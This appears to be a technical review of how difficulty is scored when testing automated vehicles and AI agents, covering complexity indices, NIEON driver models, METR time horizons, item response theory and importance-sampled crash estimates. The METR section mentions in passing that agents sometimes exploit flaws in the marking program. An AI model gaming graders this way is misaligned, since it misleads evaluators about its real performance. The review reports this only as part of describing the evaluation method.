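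None of these numbers comes directly from accident data. The weights start out equal, and a feature loses weight if it correlates strongly with others, on the grounds that it adds little information. The values for weather follow a ranking in a survey of how sensors perform in bad weather. Those for types of road user come from a 2019 paper that relied on expert evaluation. Many other scores use the analytic hierarchy process, which calculates weights from experts' comparisons of two features at a time. According to *Complexity Evaluation for Urban Intersection Scenarios in Autonomous Driving Tests* (2024), this method makes subjectivity hard to avoid.

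Adding up the factors in a scenario also ignores how they interact. A low sun and a wet road each add the same amount to the score whether they occur separately or together, even if a camera fails only when both are present. Scores that count objects also rise with objects that don't affect how the car should drive. For example, a test generator called DoppelTest produced 52 crashes that Li and colleagues trace to only four distinct situations. The other 48 differed from these only in irrelevant objects.

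A second kind of score uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here *p* is the probability of each thing another road user might do. If a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left, turn right or go straight on, the entropy is 1.10. If it goes straight on 98% of the time and turns each way 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.11. The second junction scores a tenth as much but may be more dangerous, because a system may learn to rely on the car going straight on. Entropy measures uncertainty and doesn't account for which outcomes would injure someone.

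Liu and colleagues use entropy to capture change over time, giving more weight to large jumps, such as driving from daylight into a dark tunnel. They scored 519 one-minute scenarios from recorded driving. When they scored only the individual moments, motorways dominated the most complex fifth, mainly because of the high speeds. Most of the top fifth came from cities once they included change over time. A developer who tests the most complex scenarios first would therefore test on quite different roads depending on the score used.

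A third approach, from Yu, Zheng and Qu's *Dynamic driving environment complexity quantification method and its verification* (2021), scores the driverless car's encounter with each vehicle close enough to matter. Each score uses the angle at which the two vehicles meet, and the method then combines and smooths the scores to reflect how human drivers perceive traffic. The SUNRISE review reports that the results agree with drivers' ratings of complexity. This is evidence about what people find demanding, which may differ from what is difficult for an ADS. For example, an ADS with radar may have little trouble with fog but a lot of trouble with a police officer's hand signals.

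The last approach is to train a model to predict the score. In one study described in the SUNRISE review, researchers labelled scenarios by how complex they seemed and trained a model to predict the labels from map data, video of surrounding vehicles, the weather and the time of day. This removes the need to set weights by hand, but the scores reflect the raters' idea of what is hard.

A developer can instead run the planner, the part of an ADS that chooses the car's path, in thousands of simulated scenarios, record the failures, and train a model to predict them from the scenario's parameters. Such a model comes closest to estimating difficulty, but only for that planner. Li and colleagues describe a related technique, in which a neural network learns to predict a criticality measure from simulated runs and then generates more dangerous scenarios. They caution that the technique is not guaranteed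 to find the most critical scenarios, and that most researchers set the parameter ranges by hand, without checking that a safe response still exists.

### Whether the scores predict failures

A score that correlates with failures would be useful even if its weights were arbitrary. *Complexity Evaluation for Urban Intersection Scenarios in Autonomous Driving Tests* ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, through 6,000 simulated left turns at a junction without traffic lights. The complexity score was the product of four factors: the number of vehicles, how many of them were in conflict, how disorderly their movements were and how likely they were to collide. The score correlated at 0.736 with a measure of Apollo's conflict risk and at −0.912 with Apollo's average speed.

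These correlations are high, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The outcome was a risk calculated from how close vehicles came to meeting, not a count of crashes. The complexity score also includes a measure of conflict risk between vehicles, so some correlation was likely. Apollo would also drive more slowly through a busier junction, however well it drove. The analysis excluded 1,635 runs, more than a quarter of the total, because of timeouts and "unreasonable collisions", and some of those may have been failures that a difficulty score should predict.

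The relationship also did not hold above a certain level of complexity, where the measured risk dropped abruptly because Apollo became cautious and let other vehicles go first. If a developer gave the most complex junctions the most weight, the weighted total could make Apollo look safer than it is at moderately busy ones.

Liu and colleagues tested their score on object detection instead. They sorted the 519 scenarios into four equal groups by complexity, then trained and tested a standard detection program on each. The program's accuracy and confidence generally fell from the simplest group to the most complex, though the two middle groups were close together. The result is plausible, since the score includes darkness, bad weather and hidden objects, which all make detection harder. But they tested only one detection program, and the result doesn't show whether a car would have braked in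 time.

A trained planner gave much weaker results. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, wanted to predict when a planner would be out of its depth. They calculated

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

where coverage is how often similar scenes appeared in the training data, up to a maximum of 1. They adapted the complexity part from the score by Liu and colleagues. They trained the planner on driving in Singapore, tested it in Boston and compared its planned paths with those the recorded vehicle actually took. Competence correlated with four measures of error at only −0.087 to −0.103. The correlations were statistically significant, but squaring them shows that competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The share of planned paths that ended more than two metres from the real one even rose from the lowest competence scores to the middle ones.

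Braat and colleagues suggest that a planner may still do well in an unfamiliar scene, for example by staying put behind a stopped vehicle. They also suggest that their description of the scenes left out important details. The measure of error is also imperfect, because a path can differ from the recorded one and still be safe. The score combines complexity with coverage, so we cannot tell from the study how well complexity would have done alone.

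None of these three studies tested its score against crashes on the road. They give a developer some reason to use complexity to find scenarios worth running, but not to count one failure four times as much as another.

### A human driver as the yardstick

Another way to measure difficulty is to estimate how well a specified human driver would handle the same scenario. Guidance for the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping describes a competent and careful driver for this purpose. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and starts to brake 0.75 seconds later. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s².

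In the fast cut-in, the gap would shrink by 9.2 metres before the driver touched the brake, 4.3 metres while the braking built up and 2.2 metres at full braking, a total of 15.7 metres. By this standard, if the gap is 20 metres when the driver notices the cut-in, the collision is preventable with about four metres to spare, but if it is 15 metres, the collision is not preventable. In the slow cut-in, the gap would shrink by 6.7 metres from 10, so the collision is preventable.

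A single model driver either crashes or doesn't, so a tester needs a range of reaction times to get a crash probability. With the same brakes, a driver has 1.7 seconds to start braking in the fast cut-in and 2.0 seconds in the slow one. As an invented example, if 8% of drivers took longer than 1.7 seconds and 4% took longer than 2.0, the difficulty for human drivers would be 8% in the fast cut-in and 4% in the slow one.

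Waymo uses a more elaborate model in its collision avoidance testing, which Kusano and colleagues at the company described in 2022. The tests put Waymo's system in conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent evasive action. Engineers collect the scenarios from human crash data, the company's own driving and expert knowledge, and run them in simulation. They then compare the system's collisions and serious injuries with those of a driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict".

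Engström and colleagues at Waymo based NIEON's reaction time on surprise rather than fixing it. In their model, a driver expects other people to behave normally and reacts once enough evidence has built up that they are not. The model therefore reacts sooner to a car that swerves across than to one that drifts over gradually. This seems more realistic than a fixed delay, which depends heavily on when the tester starts timing.

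Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, applied the NIEON benchmark to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, putting the simulated driver in the role of the road user who had to respond. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Matching NIEON is a stricter test than matching the average driver, because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone.

However, a set of human crashes contains only situations in which humans failed. It leaves out situations that people handle without thinking but a machine might not handle, so it favours the machine. Waymo's other sources of scenarios should reduce this bias, but engineers can only add scenarios for weaknesses they have seen or imagined. Waymo also built the model driver and ran the simulations, so an outside assessor would want to check both.

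How hard a scenario is for human drivers is better suited to setting a pass mark than to setting weights. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have avoided. Because the scenario is easy for humans, the failure would barely lower a difficulty-weighted score, even though a regulator would probably consider it among the worst failures.

### Difficulty for one system and difficulty for another

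The most fundamental objection to scoring a scenario's difficulty is that difficulty depends on both the scenario and the system driving through it. If so, a developer who measures difficulty with one system may choose the wrong tests for another, or for the next version of the same software.

Li and colleagues provide evidence for this from simulated tests of eight open-source autopilots. A common failure was to go ahead when there was too little time to get through before another vehicle. Apollo made this error in 0.8% of tests when merging at a yield sign and 29.4% when changing lanes. Another autopilot, LGSVL, made it in 31.5% of merging tests and 10.5% of lane-change tests. The rates are not strictly comparable between the two, because the tests explored the limits of each autopilot's own acceleration and braking, but changing lanes was the harder manoeuvre for Apollo and merging was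 harder for LGSVL.

The order was not consistent even within one system. Five of the eight autopilots failed some cases after passing more critical ones. Apollo did so in 3.9% of lane-change tests, and the four autopilots that each rely on a single trained AI model did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in one or two types of scenario. LMDrive, one of these four, merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind that one, which should have made no difference, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

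The starting point of a test can also affect its difficulty. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it began braking at that speed than when it had already braked from 30 m/s to 27.5 m/s. A simulation that begins in the middle of a manoeuvre may therefore be harder or easier than one that includes the approach.

These results undermine a common argument for testing the hardest scenarios first, that a system that passes them can be trusted with the easy ones. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design autopilots to behave consistently, so that passing a critical scenario is evidence of safety in milder ones. They doubt that systems built around one trained model can achieve this. Commercial systems may be more consistent than the open-source ones in the study, but a manufacturer that relies on this argument should have to show that its system is consistent.

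One argument for a common score is that difficulty is partly shared between systems. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight autopilots failed to yield in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. This fits the finding, discussed by Littlewood and Strigini, that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A developer can check how much difficulty is shared by running several systems on the same scenarios and comparing how the scenarios rank by difficulty for each one. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates task difficulty and system ability together.

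Another reply is to use a score that doesn't depend on any autopilot's decisions. Required deceleration is the same whoever is driving, and so is the set of safe responses for a given vehicle. But such a score measures what the car must do in a scenario, and the developer still has to test whether a particular system fails there. *Complexity Evaluation for Urban Intersection Scenarios in Autonomous Driving Tests* presents its score as independent of the vehicle under test but checks it only against Apollo.

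A developer can get some protection by using physical measures and a reference driver to fix the scenarios and their weights before seeing the new system's results. The developer can use failure rates from an older system to help decide where to look, but the rates in the risk sum have to come from the version that will go on sale. The developer should also run a random sample of scenarios that scored as easy. If the new system fails in many of them, the score does not measure difficulty for that system.

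## Scoring how hard a task is for an AI agent

The best-known measure of difficulty for an AI agent's task is human working time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It is a substitute for calculating difficulty from a gap or closing speed, which these tasks don't have. METR, a non-profit research organisation, uses it to give each agent a time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so its time horizon is not how long it can work alone.

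Evaluators can know how long a task takes a human before they run the system, just as they can know how complex a driving scenario is. They still have to check whether that time predicts failures.

### From human time to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR runs each agent six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff then check for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the marking. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

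ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a probability of 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. The agent's general level sets α, and the slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles. Going from one minute to two therefore lowers the log-odds as much as going from four hours to eight. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.

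Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the previous version. Most concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. Each task is self-contained, with instructions that a newcomer can follow. METR counts only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and METR reduces the weight of large families, so a family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a single task.

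METR measured human times by timing professionals with about five years' experience on average, typically with four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For example, if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours, although the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not obtain a valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so 84% of these long tasks rely on estimates, compared with about a fifth of the shorter ones.

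### A two-hour horizon at higher reliability

Suppose an invented agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Its log-odds rise by 0.6 each time the task halves in length. To reach 80%, they have to rise by 1.39, which takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings. Two hours halved 2.3 times is about 24 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Required success rate | Log-odds | Halvings from two hours | Time horizon |
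|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.7 | 9.5 minutes |
| 98% | 3.89 | 6.5 | 80 seconds |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 36 seconds |

The slope is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of just under 0.6. If an operator can accept only one failure in 100, such a "two-hour" agent is suitable only for tasks that take a person about half a minute.

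Even the half minute is an extrapolation, and it depends on the slope. With the same two-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be 2.5 seconds at a slope of 0.4 and more than two minutes at a slope of 0.8. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), one of the method's main authors, explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on very long tasks, even if it gets no worse at short ones.

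Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The 3/n rule requires the same number of trials, all without failure, to support a failure rate of 1% or less. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks had a broken marking program, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. But both come from the same two-parameter curve, as Kwa points out, so their agreement is weak evidence about the 99% horizon.

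An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If repeated runs were independent, a model's runs on a task would all have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less evidence than one run of each of six tasks. Retrying after a failure will also help less often than the curve suggests.

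### When agents outgrow the tasks

A test can separate two agents only if its tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for them, as the research group Epoch AI notes about benchmarks in general. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for that halfway point for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that her colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

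Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more because so few informative tasks were left. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a curve's parameters from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to Time Horizon 1.1. It was still the latest entry in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

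METR resumed the measurements on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the range of difficulty that can be measured, but human completion times are harder to obtain for them, since someone has to pay several professionals for days or weeks of work on each task or else rely on estimates.

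### Estimating difficulty from the results

Item response theory does not need human times. It works from results alone, much as examiners often learn how hard a question is only from who answers it correctly. A common version gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When an agent's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (*b*), the agent has a 50% chance of success. If the task's discrimination (*a*) is 1, an agent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and an agent one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. A computer finds the values of θ, *b* and *a* that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. Two tasks that half of the agents solve may have the same difficulty but different discrimination. If the stronger half solve the first task and a random half solve the second, the first has high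 discrimination and the second has discrimination near zero.

The scale that item response theory produces has no natural unit or zero point, since adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Epoch AI uses the theory to combine many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which ranks models but does not translate into hours of work. METR's method can be seen as a version of the same theory that uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task in place of an estimated difficulty.

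Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that substitution on METR's data. Their main model gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + individual effect

The function *f* can curve but must never fall as human time increases. The family effect allows similar tasks to be harder or easier as a group, and the individual effect covers whatever else makes a task unusual. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated runs tend to give similar results. A simpler model keeps the curve but omits the other additions. The comparison model is a straight-line version of METR's method with one slope for all agents, which predicted results better than METR's own version on all but one of twelve measures.

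They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using statistical models fitted to the other four. Both new statistical models beat the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones, the curves nearly coincided. The new statistical models therefore change little about the horizon estimates for the latest AI models.

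The improvement arises because the fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so human time hardly predicts difficulty in that range. In METR's data, two-minute and half-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, whereas a straight line with a slope of 0.6 would predict that an agent with a horizon of about eight minutes completes 76% of the two-minute tasks and 24% of the half-hour ones. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer gave half-hour tasks more weight than two-minute ones because they take longer, the extra weight would have almost nothing to do with the chance of failure.

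Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, from seconds to many hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the relationship stays roughly linear for longer tasks, and that it could have another flat stretch or a steep one beyond a day. They also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where its unit, hours of human work, is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well.

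In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) infer human time from AI results, rather than the reverse. They estimated task difficulties with item response theory and compared them with the human times for METR's original 170 tasks. A straight-line fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute task would take a person about 115 minutes (10 × 2.26³).

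This makes it possible to estimate how long a human would take on tasks that nobody has timed. Liu, Gala and colleagues applied the method to other benchmarks, including one of real software bugs, and found that the estimates agreed well with the human times available for those benchmarks. They also estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. This supports the trend, but the evidence is not fully independent because converting to hours relies on METR's human times.

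A human time inferred from AI failures cannot show whether human time predicts those failures. If a person needs five minutes for a task that nearly every agent fails, the method will assign it a much longer time. Item response theory also cannot place a task that no agent has solved, except somewhere above the strongest agent. Liu, Gala and colleagues left such tasks out of a set of cybersecurity challenges because the difficulty estimates would be unreliable, but a developer building a safety test would want to keep them.

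### Easy for people, hard for agents

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that use ordinary computer programs and websites. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old web portal. To do this, it has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

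When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Each task has about 27 checkpoints for partial credit, and the agent's average score with partial credit was 54.8%, so it earned about 43% of the points on the tasks it failed. Agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely had trouble with clicking, typing or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

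Many tasks that people found easy were still hard for the agents. A rough calculation shows how misleading it can be to apply human time across different kinds of work. With a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on software, and a slope of 0.6, an agent would complete about 85% of 1.6-hour tasks. A 20.6% success rate on tasks of that length implies a horizon of about 20 minutes, 36 times shorter. Part of the gap may come from stricter marking, since a single missed checkpoint counts as failure. On the software curve, a 20.6% success rate corresponds to tasks of about 57 hours, so a conversion calibrated on software, like BRIDGE's, could assign days of human work to paperwork that takes people 1.6 hours.

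METR found gaps of similar size in its own comparison of domains. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but Kwa reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. In some domains, human time and model success have no clear relationship. METR found only a weak correlation for questions about videos. The price of a freelance software job should roughly reflect the hours involved, but OpenAI found in a test of such jobs that price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa writes that he still does not know why.

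Tasks within one domain also differ in what METR calls messiness, meaning features of real work that its own tasks mostly lack, such as other people to deal with and goals that a program cannot score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of by an automatic test. For instance, an agent's code may pass every test but be so badly organised that a colleague would refuse to use it. Two tasks that take a person the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and a developer who records only the time cannot tell which is harder.

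### Criticism of the METR curve

Several critics have questioned METR's human completion times. METR discards failed attempts, so a task that three professionals fail and a fourth finishes in an hour counts as a one-hour task. Kwa replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but agrees that counting failures would lengthen the measured times. The people METR hired also knew little about each project beforehand, and someone familiar with the code would be faster. METR accepts this too and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

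*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons, treating the human completion times as uncertain. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because if METR had overestimated every human time by half, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion and the growth rate would stay the same. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could also distort the growth rate.

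Changing the tasks has a larger effect than changing the human times. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Nobody has defined a full population of software tasks that METR's 228 could fairly represent, just as nobody has a complete list of traffic scenarios.

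Kwa's general answer is that the growth rate was always the main result and that people read too much into individual horizons. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and he writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. This is a good defence of the chart as a record of progress, but it helps much less with deciding whether to release a particular agent, because that depends on how the agent performs rather than how fast the field is moving.

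Another criticism is that AI companies can train their models on any task a program can mark. Kwa concedes that it is hard to build such tests without overestimating performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the overestimate using data from OpenAI and Google on AI use within the two companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons were estimates that Naam converted from Epoch AI's index, not METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, the gap is about as large as the one between software and office tasks calculated above.

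Kwa had already cautioned that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to an agent, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The developer of the online shop's refund agent could use METR's method, but would have to time the shop's own staff on real cases and run the agent on the same cases. The developer should also check whether the cases that take staff longest are the ones the agent gets wrong. If they are not, the time a case takes staff does not show how much testing it needs.

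## Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

A developer can use a difficulty score to decide which driving scenarios to run, but results from hard scenarios do not give an accident rate on their own. If a car crashes in 10 of 1,000 severe cut-ins, its crash rate in service still depends on how often it encounters such cut-ins.

*TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, applies this objection to scenario-based testing in general. Dividing crashes by miles driven gives a reliable rate only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic, and a list of predefined scenarios does not. Testers can avoid this problem with importance sampling, which means running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real traffic, then correcting the result by their true frequency.

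### Choosing the tests

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, give each scenario a test weight:

test weight = exposure × probability that a stand-in driver crashes

Feng and colleagues call this quantity "criticality". Nobody yet knows how often the real car crashes in each scenario, so the tester uses a simple computer model of a driver as a stand-in. Feng and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of human drivers because little data on automated cars was public.

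Including exposure keeps very rare events from dominating the tests. Feng and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting a car, which is extremely dangerous but so rare that testing it would reveal almost nothing about the car's overall safety. The table uses invented figures to show the same effect for cut-ins at four distances.

| Gap | Exposure (share of cut-ins) | Stand-in crashes | Test weight | Share of tests | Each crash counts as |
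|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 98.9% | never | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| 12 m | 1% | 1 time in 100 | 0.0001 | 33.2% | 0.0301 |
| 6 m | 0.1% | 1 time in 5 | 0.0002 | 66.4% | 0.0015 |
| 2 m | 0.0001% | always | 0.000001 | 0.3% | 0.0003 |

The share of tests is the test weight divided by 0.000301, the sum of all the test weights. The stand-in always crashes when the gap is 2 metres, but such cut-ins are so rare that they make up only about three tests in 1,000.

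### Turning crashes into a rate

The last column of the table is the correction, which is the exposure divided by the share of tests. The estimate is the average of the corrected results:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ (exposure / share of tests) × result

Here *n* is the number of tests, and the result is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 tests, and the car crashes once at 12 metres, 40 times at 6 metres and three times at 2 metres. The corrected sum is 0.0301 + 40 × 0.0015 + 3 × 0.0003 = 0.091. Dividing by 1,000 gives about one crash in 11,000 cut-ins. The uncorrected rate, 44 crashes in 1,000 tests, is nearly 500 times higher.

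The single crash at 12 metres accounts for a third of the estimate. It counts 20 times as much as a crash at 6 metres because the stand-in crashes only a twentieth as often at 12 metres. The estimate therefore depends most on crashes that the stand-in does not predict, and there may be very few of them.

### When the estimate is unbiased, and when its variance is zero

An estimate is unbiased if it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole set of tests. Feng and colleagues prove that theirs is unbiased if the exposure figures are correct and every scenario in which the car might crash has some chance of being selected. The tests in the table would fail the second condition if the car could crash at a gap of 30 metres, because the tester never runs that scenario. Feng and colleagues meet this condition by drawing most tests from a library of the scenarios with the highest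 test weights and the rest, 5% or 10% in their experiments, at random from all the other scenarios.

Variance measures how much the estimate would change from one repetition to the next. According to Feng and colleagues, the variance is zero if all tests come from the library, the car never crashes in scenarios outside the library, and the car's crash probability is the same multiple of the stand-in's in every scenario. For example, if the car crashed half as often as the stand-in at every gap, every scenario would give the same estimate, and one test would be enough.

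However, this proof treats the car's crash probability in a scenario as known after one run. A single real run shows only whether the car crashed, so it cannot reveal a 1% chance of crashing. With pass/fail results, some variance remains even if the stand-in is perfect, unless the car crashes every time in every library scenario.

### The severe cut-in, worked through

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is severe, the car crashes in 1% of severe cut-ins, and it never crashes in the rest. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one crash in 100,000 cut-ins.

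O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the usual formula for the size of the error relative to the true probability *p* after *n* runs:

relative standard error ≈ √((1 − p) / (n × p))

A relative standard error of 10% requires n = 100 × (1 − p) / p runs, where *p* is the probability of a crash in each run. If the tester draws cut-ins as they occur in traffic, *p* is 0.00001 and the tester needs about 10 million runs. If the tester runs only severe cut-ins, *p* is 0.01 and the tester needs 9,900. The tester then multiplies the estimated crash rate by the exposure of 0.001 to get the rate for all cut-ins. The tester sees about 100 crashes either way, but running only severe cut-ins produces them in about one-thousandth as many runs.

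If the car also crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, the true rate doubles to about two in 100,000. A tester who runs only severe cut-ins sees none of the additional crashes and still reports one in 100,000, give or take 10%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out the additional crash rate at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 ordinary runs without a crash. That brings the total to 309,900 runs, still 32 times fewer than 10 million. But a developer who wants to show that ordinary cut-ins add no more than a tenth to the rate needs 3 million crash-free ordinary runs, which makes the total only about three times fewer than 10 million.

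Running a few random tests outside the library makes the estimate unbiased but does not solve this problem, because almost any single estimate will still be wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tests are ordinary cut-ins, and the chance that at least one of them ends in a crash is 0.5%. In 199 cases out of 200, the tester sees no such crash and reports about half the true rate. In the remaining case, the correction for that one crash makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

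*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer should therefore not assume that the crash rate in ordinary driving is zero. Most driving is ordinary, so the figure does not show that ordinary driving is riskier per mile than other driving.

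### How much testing the method has saved

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) compared weighted tests with simulated ordinary driving in three cases. In the motorway exit case, a failure meant missing the exit rather than crashing. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous motorway traffic and tested two cars over runs of 400 metres. The margin of error in the table is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate.

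| Study | Test | Ordinary runs | Weighted runs | Speed-up | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2019 | Cut-in | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 | 30% |
| | Motorway exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 | 20% |
| | Following a car for 30 seconds | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 | 20% |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Motorway traffic, first car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 | 30% |
| | Motorway traffic, second car | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 | 30% |

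In the 2021 study, a computer calculated a test weight every second for each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle might make. It then picked the most threatening vehicle and made its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. For each altered manoeuvre, the natural probability is divided by the probability in the test, and the correction for a run is the product of these ratios. If the only altered manoeuvre is a cut-in that drivers would make at one such moment in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in two, a crash in that run counts as 0.0002 of a crash.

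The program changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres made by vehicles near the car, because changing many would make the corrections very uneven. Even so, the second car crashed in 4.6% of runs, or about once every 5.4 miles. After correction, the estimate was one crash every 1.54 million miles.

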